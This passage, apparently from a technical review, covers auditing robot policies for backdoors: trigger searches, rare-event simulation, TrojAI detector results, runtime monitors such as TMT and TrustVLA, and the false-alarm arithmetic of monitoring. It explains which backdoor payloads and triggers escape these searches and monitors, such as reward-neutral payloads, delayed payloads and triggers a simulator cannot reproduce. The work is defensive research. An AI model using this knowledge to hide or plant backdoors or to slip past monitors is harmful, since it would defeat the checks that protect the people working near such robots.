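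The search could easily miss a trigger of this type if the control points are too far apart. If a signal has one control point every two seconds, its fastest regular oscillation takes four seconds per cycle, so the optimiser can't find a trigger that oscillates once every two seconds, however long it runs. Closer control points would bring that trigger into the search, but would also add many irregular signals in which the important frequency is weak.

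A search over frequency would be much smaller. An auditor could disturb the simulated car with a sine wave, measure how strongly it reacts, and repeat this at 200 frequencies. A tall, narrow peak in the response curve would show where the controller amplifies disturbances. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate this curve directly from the equations. Burbano and colleagues propose related defences, which limit the greatest amplification that a trigger could produce. Searching by frequency depends on knowing the form of the trigger, much as knowing that the payload was an echo helped entrants in the space agency's competition. A sweep of sine waves would not find the forklift, the beeper and the pedestrian.

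### Rare-event simulation and adaptive stress testing

Falsification looks for one failure, while rare-event simulation also estimates how often a failure would occur under ordinary conditions. If a failure occurs in one in a million rollouts, an auditor who simply runs the simulator needs about three million rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A method called splitting needs far fewer. The auditor sets a series of intermediate levels, such as the robot coming within 3 m of a person, then 2 m, then 1 m. The program runs 1,000 rollouts, keeps those that reach the first level, and starts new rollouts from copies of them with fresh random events. It does the same at each further level. If a tenth of the rollouts pass each of six levels, the probability of failure is

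0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

and the program has found it with about 6,000 rollouts instead of millions. Chen and colleagues describe REStore, an earlier defence for classifiers, as using rare-event sampling of this general kind to recover triggers with only black-box access.

Splitting works only if the program can detect when a rollout is partly successful. The narrow basin problem therefore recurs when a backdoor changes the robot's behaviour only after the third event in a sequence. The robot stays 3 m from everyone until then, even if the forklift has already reversed, so the program can't identify which rollouts are closer to activating the backdoor and should be copied.

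Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Engineers have used it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. At each step, a tree search or a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance x(t), such as a gust of wind or a measurement error, and receives a score at the end:

score = Σ log p( x(t) ) if the system fails

score = Σ log p( x(t) ) − penalty − distance to failure if it does not

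Here p(x(t)) is the probability of the disturbance x(t) in normal operation. The penalty steers the search towards failures, the distance term gives near misses a higher score, and the logarithms give likely disturbances a higher score than unlikely ones.

Plan2Cleanse is close to this method without the probability term. The difference matters because an attacker chooses a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. Stress testing would rank a common failure, such as a robot skidding on a wet floor, above a planted sequence that would very rarely occur naturally. An auditor looking for a backdoor should give the probability term little weight, but still exclude events that nobody could stage. In-distribution triggers fall between the two cases, since every part of the sequence may be common even though the whole is rare.

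### Reinforcement learning in the TrojAI programme

The US TrojAI programme ran rounds of tests of detectors on policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. Reese and colleagues give average scores for three of these rounds. As in the TIJO tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Environment | Trigger | Models | Detectors counted | Average score |
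|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with lava, 2023 | Lava squares in the shape of a cross | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Memory task, 2024 | Pattern of wall colours | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Wheeled robot with lidar, 2024 | Bystanders moving in formation | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages include only detectors that had already scored at least 0.85 and met two other conditions, so they describe the best entries rather than typical ones.

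In the memory task, the trigger and the payload are separated in time. The agent sees an object in one room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. In a backdoored agent, a certain pattern of wall colours reverses the choice. The agent can no longer see the pattern by the time it turns towards an object, so it has to remember both the first object and the trigger. Twelve of the 17 detectors were wrong about one of the 48 models.

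Detectors were right about 95% of the time for agents with lower rewards on the clean memory task, and 85% of the time for those with higher rewards. Reese and colleagues warn that they could not control such performance measures well enough to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, detectors are less reliable on robots that work well, which are the ones buyers will mostly want to audit.

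Several successful detectors never ran the policy. One calculated statistics of the weights and passed them to a classifier, scoring 0.99 in an earlier lava round and 0.95 in the one shown above. Checking all the models took 616 seconds in the earlier round and 1,002 in the later one. Another detector used a weighted sum of the raw weights to separate clean from backdoored models, and its basic version scored 1.00 and 0.89 in the same two rounds.

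These methods don't have to deal with sequences, rollouts or delayed payloads, but they need many labelled example models, which the buyer of a single robot doesn't have. The second detector's training sets contained 238 and 222 models, built for the same tasks as the models under test. Many of the TrojAI agents were small networks, on which weight analysis works best. These methods also give only a probability that a backdoor exists, so an engineer would still have to search for the events that activate it.

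### Payloads that cost no reward

All the payloads in these tests lower the agent's reward. The backdoored players in *PolicyCleanse* fall over or stop competing. In the TrojAI environments, the test team reversed the reward during training whenever the trigger appeared. A success rate of 0.997 therefore shows that tree search can find triggers for payloads that make a robot fail, but not whether it can find triggers for payloads that leave the reward unchanged.

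Some payloads increase the robot's reward, which would steer a search for lost reward away from the trigger. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point per crate and loses 0.01 points per second, and the trigger makes it take a shortcut through the pedestrian lane. If this saves three seconds, the triggered robot earns 0.03 points more than usual. The search would rate the trigger as slightly worse than no trigger and move on to another branch.

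A payload that reduces reward slowly can also escape detection. Guo, Li and colleagues tested backdoors whose payload took 14% to 59% more steps to make the player fail, and their own method did not find them. The attack also became much less effective, so they conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use it. That may be true of an attacker who wants a robot to collapse mid-race, but one who wants one crate in 50 to go to the wrong loading bay does not need the payload to work quickly.

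Chen and colleagues reply that the auditor can add other undesirable behaviours to the reward. This makes the search much more general, but the auditor has to think of each behaviour first.

Checking many requirements at once adds little computing time, because running the simulator takes most of it. A program can score every rollout for speed, distance from people, entry into forbidden lanes, dropped crates and anything else on the list. Guiding the search takes more, because each requirement may lead it in a different direction. With 20 requirements, the auditor can run 20 separate searches that share their recorded rollouts, or run one search that follows whichever requirement is closest to failing and risk neglecting the others.

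An auditor could also look for a lasting change in behaviour without deciding in advance whether it is harmful. *PolicyCleanse* already checks whether the suspect recovers after its opponent stops moving, but measures only the reward. For a policy with an internal memory, the auditor could play a candidate sequence, then return the simulated warehouse to its starting state without clearing the policy's memory. A second copy of the policy would start in the same place with an empty memory. If the two then drove differently, the sequence must have left something in the first copy's memory that affects its driving.

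Neither *PolicyCleanse* nor *Plan2Cleanse* tries this comparison. It can't detect a backdoor in a policy that has no memory and reacts only to what it senses now. Some lasting changes in behaviour are also reasonable. A robot that has just seen a forklift enter an aisle should avoid that aisle for a while, so the auditor would still have to decide which changes made sense.

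## False alarms from trigger searches and from monitors that run during operation

A trigger search returns the best candidate its optimiser has tried, even when the model has no backdoor. The auditor then has to decide whether that candidate is effective enough to be suspicious. Candidates often look effective even in a clean network, because the network adds up thousands of small contributions.

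Suppose a clean policy's steering command depends on n sensor readings, and g is the gradient of that command. A change to the readings of total length r shifts the command by about

r · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. For random sensor noise, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.01 for 10,000 readings. A search can line the change up with the gradient so that cos θ is 1. A change no larger than ordinary noise then moves the command a hundred times as far. A policy can cope with noise for years and still be easy to disturb with a search.

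Averaging over contexts removes changes that work in only one situation, but changes that work in many can remain. If the gradient in every aisle has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the same direction, a single change along that direction moves the command ten times as far as noise does in every aisle.

Repeating the search also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's length or the payload's delay might run 400 searches, one for each combination of 20 lengths and 20 delays. If each search has a 0.1% chance of producing a convincing candidate in a clean model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%.

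### Natural triggers in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that many detectors misjudge, not just one. For each of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, the test team took each competing team's best detector and counted how many of these detectors judged each model correctly. For 126 of the 1,730 clean models (7.3%), at least half of the detectors were wrong. This share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

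The test team looked for what these 126 models had in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models from the same round. In the fourth round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and the misjudged models tended to have had the strongest version. Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed inputs to make a model more robust. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors correctly judged many other clean models that shared these settings. The comparison doesn't show that the settings caused the errors or that the misjudged models contained natural triggers.

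In a second experiment, the test team searched directly for natural triggers in image models from the eleventh round, which recognise traffic signs. The team optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign or in a corner of the picture, with five random starts for each model. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did. On average, the searches worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones.

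Some small patches worked on more than 80% of pictures, but only in backdoored models, and many of these were rediscoveries of a planted trigger. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger. Excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

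Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are a weaker kind of vulnerability and did not distort the programme's scores, but this conclusion depends on the limit on trigger size. A large corner patch, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide image, consistently fooled clean models. An auditor who searches through sounds or joint angles has to decide what counts as a small trigger, and a limit set too high could make every clean model look backdoored.

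Some natural triggers need no search because they already occur in ordinary data. Reese and colleagues looked for these in a clean model that classifies satellite pictures by type of building. They compared its error rates under two conditions, such as two times of day, for pictures of the same type of building:

z = ( p − p' ) / √[ q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n') ]

Here p and p' are the error rates under the two conditions, n and n' are the numbers of pictures, and q is the error rate for all the pictures. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate on the rest with a z of −14.3. The team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, so a z of 2 or 3 would be weak evidence of a real difference, but a magnitude of 14 is far beyond what chance would produce.

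An operator could apply the same formula to the robot's logs. If the warehouse robot fails 40 of 1,000 runs on a wet floor and 10 of 1,000 on a dry one, z is 4.3. Listing such weaknesses before the search would help the auditor recognise them in the results.

### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

The oldest test looks at the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse flags a label if an unusually small patch is enough to make the model predict it, and the traffic-sign results support treating a small change with a very strong effect as suspicious. But many sensor triggers have no meaningful size because they consist of ordinary readings, such as a lava cross, a particular person's voice or a starting pose a few degrees from normal.

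An auditor with a clean reference model can test a candidate trigger on both it and the suspect model. If the reference model responds just as strongly, the cause is probably something the models share, such as training data. The siren in the speech-recognition experiments easily passes this test because it ruined the backdoored model's transcripts but barely affected the clean model's.

A candidate trigger that works only on the suspect model is weaker evidence than it seems, because clean models also differ from each other, as Jung and Park's humanoid policies did. Suppose one clean policy in ten has a certain quirk by chance. If the suspect has it, there is a 35% chance that none of ten clean reference policies will. The auditor would need 29 references to bring that chance below 5%, and the buyer of a warehouse robot is unlikely to have any.

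The third test is whether the trigger works consistently across contexts. An attacker trains a planted trigger to work everywhere, while a natural trigger often depends on the scene. Xiang and colleagues' search for added points relied partly on this difference. However, it's hard to set a general cut-off. The planted trigger in *StepTrigger* worked on 76.25% of samples, so the 80% cut-off from the traffic-sign models would class it as natural. Natural shortcuts can also be very consistent, as the humanoids' dependence on their starting pose shows.

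These tests are most useful together. A small change that works in nearly every context and has no effect on several clean references would be hard to explain as a false alarm. In practice, many candidates will pass one test and fail another, and an engineer will have to investigate them.

### How many clean models the searches have faced

A false-positive rate is only as good as the number of clean models behind it. If a search flags none of n clean models, the highest true rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

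1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Search | Clean models | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse, simulated ants | 50 | 0 | 6% |
| PolicyCleanse, simulated humanoids | 50 | 0 | 6% |
| Microsoft's scanner, language models | 13 | 0 | about 20% |
| Single-point search, 3D object classifiers | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| Winning search, telemetry forecasters | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Plan2Cleanse, several environments | Not given | 0 | Unknown |

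A search would have to examine 59 clean models without a false alarm to show that its false alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. None of the searches in the table reaches 59 for any one kind of model, and the only robots among those models are simulated runners.

Chen and colleagues ran their full procedure on benign models in all their environments and found no valid triggers, but they don't say how many models they tested. Some of the successes of random search on backdoored ants might have been ordinary bad runs. This result makes that less likely, because if bad runs were common, a guided search for lost reward should have found them in benign ants too.

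The paper's main table also includes a row called "Normal Agent", which has zero detections everywhere. This agent was a backdoored policy running without its trigger, so the row shows that the policy didn't fail on its own, but it doesn't test the search on a clean model.

In the Atari experiments, a clean model came close to being flagged. The program divides each frame into 49 cells and paints over them one at a time. If painting over exactly one cell changes the agent's action, that cell gets a vote. In four backdoored agents, the cell with the trigger received between 70% and 94% of the votes. In a benign agent shown the same kind of trigger, only 18 of 1,000 frames produced a vote, and the leading cell received nine of those votes. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a detection because a cell needs more than half the votes.

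For one backdoored agent, the trigger's cell won 14 of 15 votes, only five more than the benign agent's leading cell, with 1,000 frames for each agent. The published rule for accepting a trigger requires only that a single cell have the most votes, not a majority. The benign agent would have met that rule unless its other nine votes all went to one cell.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

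Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few of the models it checks have backdoors. Suppose 1 model in 100 is backdoored, and a search detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the search flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the search flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are backdoored. In the TrojAI contest's test sets, roughly half of the models had backdoors, and at that proportion 95% of the same search's flags would be correct.

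The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The 1 in 100 figure is an assumption, since there is no survey of backdoors in robots on sale. If it were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. The false-positive rate matters just as much. If the 1 in 100 figure is right, nearly half of the flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 3% would be at 28%, the highest plausible rate for the search on 3D objects.

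A clean result lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, because ten of the 9,415 models that pass the search have one. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to whatever kind of trigger an attacker would use.

Running a second detector on the flagged models should help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 81 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones would remain, and 77% of the flags would be correct. The TrojAI results suggest that mistakes are not independent. If four detectors each misjudged 5% of clean models at random, only 1.4% of clean models would be misjudged by two or more detectors. In TrojAI, 7.3% were misjudged by at least half of the teams. Part of the gap may come from detectors with error rates above 5%, but some clean models seem to be difficult for every team.

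### Monitoring a robot policy with TMT

A monitor checks for a trigger each time the robot acts, instead of searching for one in advance. Each check can produce a false alarm.

The monitor in *TMT*, released in October 2026, consists of two small networks that the operator trains on benign rollouts, leaving the policy itself unchanged. The first network learns what the policy's inputs normally look like once the policy has converted the camera images and the instruction into embeddings. During training, the program blends a benign set of embeddings X with random noise ε, and the network f learns to predict ε − X. When there is no noise in the blend, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages out to zero. The monitor can therefore score a new input with

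s = ‖ X + f(X) ‖² / (number of values in X)

which is close to zero for familiar inputs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The network also receives a summary of the previous input, since a robot's view normally changes gradually.

The second network learns to predict how the embeddings change between each pair of neighbouring layers in the policy, and the monitor averages its largest errors to get a score. A trigger that looks harmless at the input may still cause unusual changes in the later layers. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. The threshold for the input score is the 99th percentile of the highest scores in benign rollouts, plus a margin.

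The researchers trained the monitor on three household tasks in simulation and tested it on others. They used three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail when a white patch is in view, GoBA makes it pick up a box the attacker chose, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The policy chooses a short sequence of actions at a time, and each choice is one query.

| Attack | Triggered rollouts detected | Detected by input score alone | Average delay, in queries | Benign rollouts rejected |
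|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 0.57% | 0.28 | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 15.2% | 5.68 | 0% |

The third column matters most to a new owner because the monitor has only the input score until it confirms its first incident, and that score missed almost every GoBA rollout on unfamiliar tasks. On familiar tasks, it detected at least 95% of triggered rollouts for each of the three attacks. The owner could therefore get much better early protection by recording benign rollouts of every task the robot will do.

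The delays exclude rollouts in which the monitor never raised an alarm. If a query covers a fifth of a second, a delay of 5.68 queries is about 1.1 seconds. An alarm after that delay is early enough to stop a robot from driving across a warehouse, but too late to stop a gripper from dropping an object on someone's foot.

*TMT* reports that the monitor caught every GoBA rollout on two unfamiliar tasks with a real arm and rejected no benign ones. With 30 benign rollouts per task, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 5%. A much simpler anomaly detector, which checks only the robot's joint state, did equally well in this test. But in the simulated GoBA test it caught only 0.57% of triggered rollouts and rejected 37.43% of benign ones, probably because it reacted to the unfamiliar tasks.

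### Finding and repairing the trigger with TrustVLA

TrustVLA (Fu et al., July 2026) is designed to remove a visual trigger from the camera image so that the robot can keep working.

It begins by measuring how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image. At every layer, the program treats the policy's internal state as evidence for the different tokens it could output, and computes

uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

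where V is the size of the vocabulary and E is the total evidence. In a normal scene, uncertainty varies from place to place. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger made it almost uniform across the image. The program combines this sign with two related ones into a single score and compares it with a threshold set on clean episodes.

If the score is too high, the program looks for the cause among the parts of the image that receive much more attention in the policy's later layers than in its layers overall. It covers small groups of these parts, up to about 6% of the image, and recalculates the score each time. A group counts as the trigger only if covering it brings the score back to normal. The program then fills in that area to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no group meets this condition, the program switches to a fail-safe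 mode.

In simulation, the detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA episodes and all 2,000 episodes of INFUSE, the attack that survives fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for each attack, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.15% per episode. It also ignored harmless white and grey patches in another 40 episodes, which suggests that it doesn't react to every unfamiliar object. On a real arm, the trigger had cut successes to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks, and the repair raised them to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other.

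These results depend on calibrating the threshold with enough clean samples. When Fu and colleagues used only five, the score wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean samples. With 40, it wrongly flagged 2.5%. These rates are for individual measurements, not whole episodes.

False-alarm rates also depend on the attack. When *TMT* tested TrustVLA on GoBA, TrustVLA detected 18% of triggered rollouts and rejected 50.86% of benign ones. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this high rejection rate, because TrustVLA still rejected 22.2% of benign rollouts when it had clean data from every task. On the BadVLA model, it rejected 0.57% of benign rollouts on unfamiliar tasks. The rate varies greatly between policies, so an operator can't assume that a published figure will apply to a different robot.

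### Monitors for agents trained by trial and error

Vyas and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple monitor could catch an in-distribution trigger, the lava cross. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons in the agent's network over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the normal range of each, such as its 2nd to 98th percentile. The monitor counts the neurons outside their range and flags the episode if there are too many. With this range, about 4% of clean readings fall outside by definition, or two to three neurons at any moment, so the limit has to be higher than that.

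The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared nine ranges and 80 limits and reported the best combination, which an operator who had never seen the trigger couldn't have identified.

A monitor without access to the network has to rely on behaviour. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to 20,000 clean episodes and use its uncertainty as the alarm score. The principle is easy to see with a single recorded step. If a new step is at distance d from it, the uncertainty is

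1 − exp( −d² / ℓ² )

where ℓ sets how far one observation's influence reaches. At a tenth of ℓ the uncertainty is 0.01, and at twice ℓ it is 0.98. A backdoored agent that starts to behave strangely moves away from the recorded steps, and its score rises.

The model evaluates each step as part of a complete episode, but a running robot's future steps haven't happened yet. The program therefore fills in the missing steps with endings from recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty with each ending, and averages the middle half of the results. Across seven games, the score averaged about 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

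It also worked on backdoors written as an explicit rule that switches to a second policy when the trigger appears. PolicyCleanse scored 0.50 on these, no better than chance, which Guo and Huang attribute to the rule bypassing the trained policy. A monitor can still detect the payload.

The monitor's drawback is its high rate of false alarms. In tests against a recent attack on two Atari games, it caught 75% of triggered steps in one game and 80% in the other, but wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a clean 200-step episode, the longest in these tests, would raise about 20 false alarms.

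### False alarms over a working shift

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second for eight hours makes

50 × 3,600 × 8 = 1,440,000 decisions

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per decision, the monitor will raise about 14 false alarms per shift, or about 3,600 over a year of 250 shifts. If someone plays the warble once in that year, the operator has to recognise one real alarm among them.

To limit false alarms to one a shift, the rate must be below 1 in 1.44 million. An operator can check this by letting the monitor run without acting on its alarms. Three shifts without an alarm would be just enough to show this with 95% confidence, if those shifts are typical of the robot's work.

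Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but the monitor could miss more triggers. At *PolicyGuard*'s false-alarm rate of 10% per step, five consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, if each step were independent. That would reduce the total to roughly 14 a shift. The monitor catches only about 75% of triggered steps, so under the same assumption it would flag any given five in a row only 24% of the time. In practice, steps aren't independent. A robot's view hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second, so an odd reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next four.

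Rates per decision and rates per rollout can't be compared directly, because a rollout counts as one false alarm no matter how many of its decisions raise one. TMT's rate, for example, is 0.57% per rollout. If a rollout has 60 queries and each false alarm lasts for a single query, the rate per query is about 1 in 10,500. If each lasts for 30 queries, the rate per query is about 1 in 350, although the operator sees the same number of interrupted rollouts.

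Rollout length also matters, since a longer rollout has more chances for a false alarm. Counting separate interruptions per hour or per shift gives a fairer comparison. If the warehouse robot completes a task every 30 seconds, it completes 960 in an eight-hour shift. A rate of 0.57% per rollout then means five or six interruptions per shift, and 8.57% means about 82. Even 0.15%, the highest plausible rate given Fu and colleagues' clean episodes, would mean one or two.

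### What an unnecessary stop costs

A false alarm can do more harm in a moving robot than in an office computer, because the robot can't always stop safely. A robot moving at 2 m/s and braking gently, at 1 m/s², needs 2 metres to stop. Braking harder shortens the distance but may throw off the load. Crates with a friction coefficient of 0.2 start to slide once the braking exceeds about 2 m/s². A two-legged robot may fall if its motors cut out mid-step, and an arm that drops a knife in response to an alarm may cause the kind of injury the monitor was meant to prevent.

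Stops also reduce working time. If a technician needs five minutes to check and restart the robot, 14 false alarms take up about 70 minutes, or 15% of the shift. People who do this every day are likely to stop checking the robot before they restart it, even when an alarm is real.

The operator can reduce the disruption from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The robot might slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, which works only if someone is available and has time to understand the situation.

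Repairing the input, as TrustVLA does, lets the robot keep moving. A mistaken repair could erase something real, such as a small obstacle. The 4,000 clean episodes don't measure that risk because none of them set off a repair.

A false alarm does little harm if the robot replans its next action instead, as in Chen and colleagues' repair method. The program simulates the policy's original choice along with other options, and usually selects it if it was sensible. The method needs a simulator running next to the robot and enough time to use it. Replanning took an average of 26 milliseconds for the wireless-network controller, but a robot that makes 50 decisions a second has only 20 milliseconds between them. For the humanoid, each replanned action took about 2,000 simulation steps.

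## What an audit of a robot can establish

Suppose the company that runs the warehouse has bought its robot's policy from a supplier and wants to check it for backdoors before deploying it. Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of this kind, so the company would have to combine methods that researchers have tested separately.

### Deciding what to look for

The auditor first defines the payloads, because a search can only find behaviour that its score treats as abnormal. Each payload is the breach of a measurable requirement, as in falsification, because "harms someone" is too vague for a program to score. Payloads might include driving too close to people, entering the pedestrian lane, dropping a crate, ignoring a stop command and delivering to the wrong loading bay. If the company decides that wrong deliveries aren't worth the computing time needed to search for them, the final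 report should record that the audit did not cover them.

Next, the auditor lists everything that can influence the policy. Cameras, lidar, the microphone and body sensors are the obvious inputs. The policy may also receive the time, the battery level, a map or messages from the server that coordinates the fleet, and any of these could carry a trigger.

A robot's software also has several parts that an attacker could tamper with. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists vision-language models, adapters and toolkits that connect to ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. It describes attacks that work through the examples in a language model's prompt. These attacks can leave the model's weights unchanged, so the auditor needs the full prompt as well as the model files.

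For each input, the auditor notes its range of possible values and who could change it. A visitor can play a sound or carry an object into an aisle, but only a technician can set the arm's starting pose. Someone who has broken into the robot's network could write any value. These notes define the set of changes, Δ, that the search will cover.

Finally, the auditor asks the supplier for the policy's weights, the training data and the base model the supplier fine-tuned. If the base model is public, the auditor should download it from its original publisher, because the supplier's copy could contain the same backdoor as the policy.

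### Choosing a method

The method depends largely on what the supplier provides. The TrojAI results support using weight analysis for small models and trigger search for large ones, where the statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights become too faint to detect. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best with a reference set of many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

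| What the auditor has | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A small model, its weights and a reference set | Weight analysis | Does not reveal the trigger |
| A large model and its weights | Trigger search by gradient | Heavy computation; natural triggers |
| A trusted base model as well | Comparing both models' responses to each candidate | Misses a backdoor that both models share |
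| Queries and a simulator | Tree search or falsification | Misses payloads outside the score |

The buyer of a single robot has no reference set. TrojAI's teams worked on this problem too, and one of their most successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect had a backdoor, it differed from its students in statistical tests, presumably because students that never see the trigger don't learn the payload.

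A detector's good results on one kind of model are weak evidence that it will work on another. Reese and colleagues found that techniques for images often failed on language, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Even within one field, many detectors worked on a new network design or dataset but were extremely sensitive to the form of the trigger and to training settings, such as the learning rate. The programme did not cover audio or speech. A high score on small agents in a lava grid is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a warehouse robot that uses audio input.

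Using several different methods should help. When the test teams combined detectors from different research groups, the combinations did better than those built from a single group's detectors.

### Searching, then replaying the candidates

The auditor searches one input at a time before trying combinations. With eight inputs and six hours per search, about as long as one took in *PolicyCleanse*, the first round takes two days. Even if larger groups take no longer to search, the 28 pairs take another week, the 56 groups of three take two more weeks, and the 70 groups of four take another two and a half weeks, for a total of about 40 days.

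The notes on who controls each input can shorten this list. If the company is mainly worried about visitors, it can skip combinations that include the arm's starting pose, but not if it also suspects a technician.

The auditor then needs to replay every promising candidate more than once, in contexts that the search did not use, because some triggers work only occasionally. If a trigger works 5% of the time, the auditor needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

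The auditor then tests the remaining candidate triggers on the real robot, behind a fence and with a dummy in place of a person. The fence allows the auditor to run the robot at full speed. Slowing it down for safety would change the joint velocities and the timing of events, so a trigger that depends on either may stop working.

An engineer then has to work out what the recovered pattern is, which can be difficult even with pictures. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a tool that uses an image-generating model to make recovered triggers easier to recognise. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify its results from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 100, 92% recognised a clownfish, 17% a strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture. FEUD still had the competition's second-highest average score. People have much less practice at recognising patterns in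 lidar scans or joint angles.

If the audit confirms a backdoor, the company would do better to reject the policy than to repair it. TrojAI's repair methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can produce false results in a search by including effects that don't occur in the real world. Suppose the simulator sometimes lets a crate overlap slightly with the robot's arm, and the arm jerks when the software pushes them apart. The search may find a way to cause this jerk and return it as a dangerous trigger, although no real crate could cause it.

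Searching makes such errors worse because it picks out the most extreme results. For example, a million harmless candidates might all leave the robot equally far from people. If the simulator's estimates of that distance have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the worst-looking candidate will seem to bring the robot about 49 cm closer to someone than it really does. A second simulator with different physics software would expose many of these false candidates, since it is unlikely to make the same errors.

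A search in a simulator will also miss any trigger that the simulator can't reproduce, and its results won't show that anything was missed. A simulator with a perfectly flat floor can't produce the foot forces that served as the trigger in *StepTrigger*, and one with an ideal microphone can't reproduce how a real microphone might turn ultrasound into audible noise.

Chen and colleagues argue that their method can tolerate moderate simulator errors because it compares short simulated runs with each other. If the simulated floor is slightly too slippery, it is too slippery in every run, and the comparison may still be right. This argument is strongest for their repair method, which plans only a few steps ahead, because errors accumulate over a long sequence. A robot whose simulated heading is off by one degree will be 35 cm out of position after 20 metres, which could decide whether it passes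 a person safely. Comparing runs also can't reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out, because the effect is missing from every run.

The auditor can check the simulator against the robot's own logs. To do this, the auditor recreates a recorded scene in the simulator, runs the policy on both the real and the simulated sensor readings, and compares the actions. If the actions often differ, the policy's behaviour in the simulator is a poor guide to its behaviour in the warehouse. This check covers only situations in the logs, so the auditor should also record unusual ones, such as wet floors, loose stones and loud noises.

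### What it means to find nothing

The simplest audit runs the robot through n random tasks and counts failures. If there are none, the highest plausible failure rate per task, p, follows from the formula already used for false alarms:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a robot that completes 960 tasks in a shift could still fail once every three or four shifts.

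This calculation assumes that the random tasks resemble the robot's future work, and an attacker can choose a trigger that makes this false. Let q be the chance that an ordinary task contains the trigger, and s the attack success rate. The failure rate due to the backdoor is then

p = q × s

and the tests limit only this product. If s is 90% and the warble occurs by chance in one task in a billion, the company would need more than three billion tasks to have a good chance of seeing the payload. On the day the attacker plays the warble, q becomes 1 and the robot fails nine times out of ten. Ten thousand successful tasks, or ten million, provide almost no evidence about that day.

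A trigger search looks for the warble deliberately, so its failure to find one can be better evidence. How much better depends on how often the search finds triggers that are really there. The auditor can measure this by running the search on copies of the policy that contain known backdoors, without telling the people who run it which copies those are. If the search finds all 20 planted triggers, its detection rate is probably at least

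0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%

for triggers of that kind. Suppose the chance of a backdoor was 1 in 100 before the audit. With an 86% detection rate and no false alarms, finding nothing lowers it to about 1 in 710. But if half of all attackers would use triggers outside Δ, the search would find only 43% of backdoors, and the chance falls only to about 1 in 175. Widening the search may therefore be worth more than refining it. For a backdoor of the cryptographic type, which no feasible search can find, a clean result changes nothing.

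The planted test triggers may also be easier to find than an attacker's. Reese and colleagues report two experiments that tested detectors on weaker backdoors than the ones they were built to find. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' scores typically fell by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In the other experiment, on 12 larger language models, the scores of four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who has many chances to use a backdoor may be content with a weak one.

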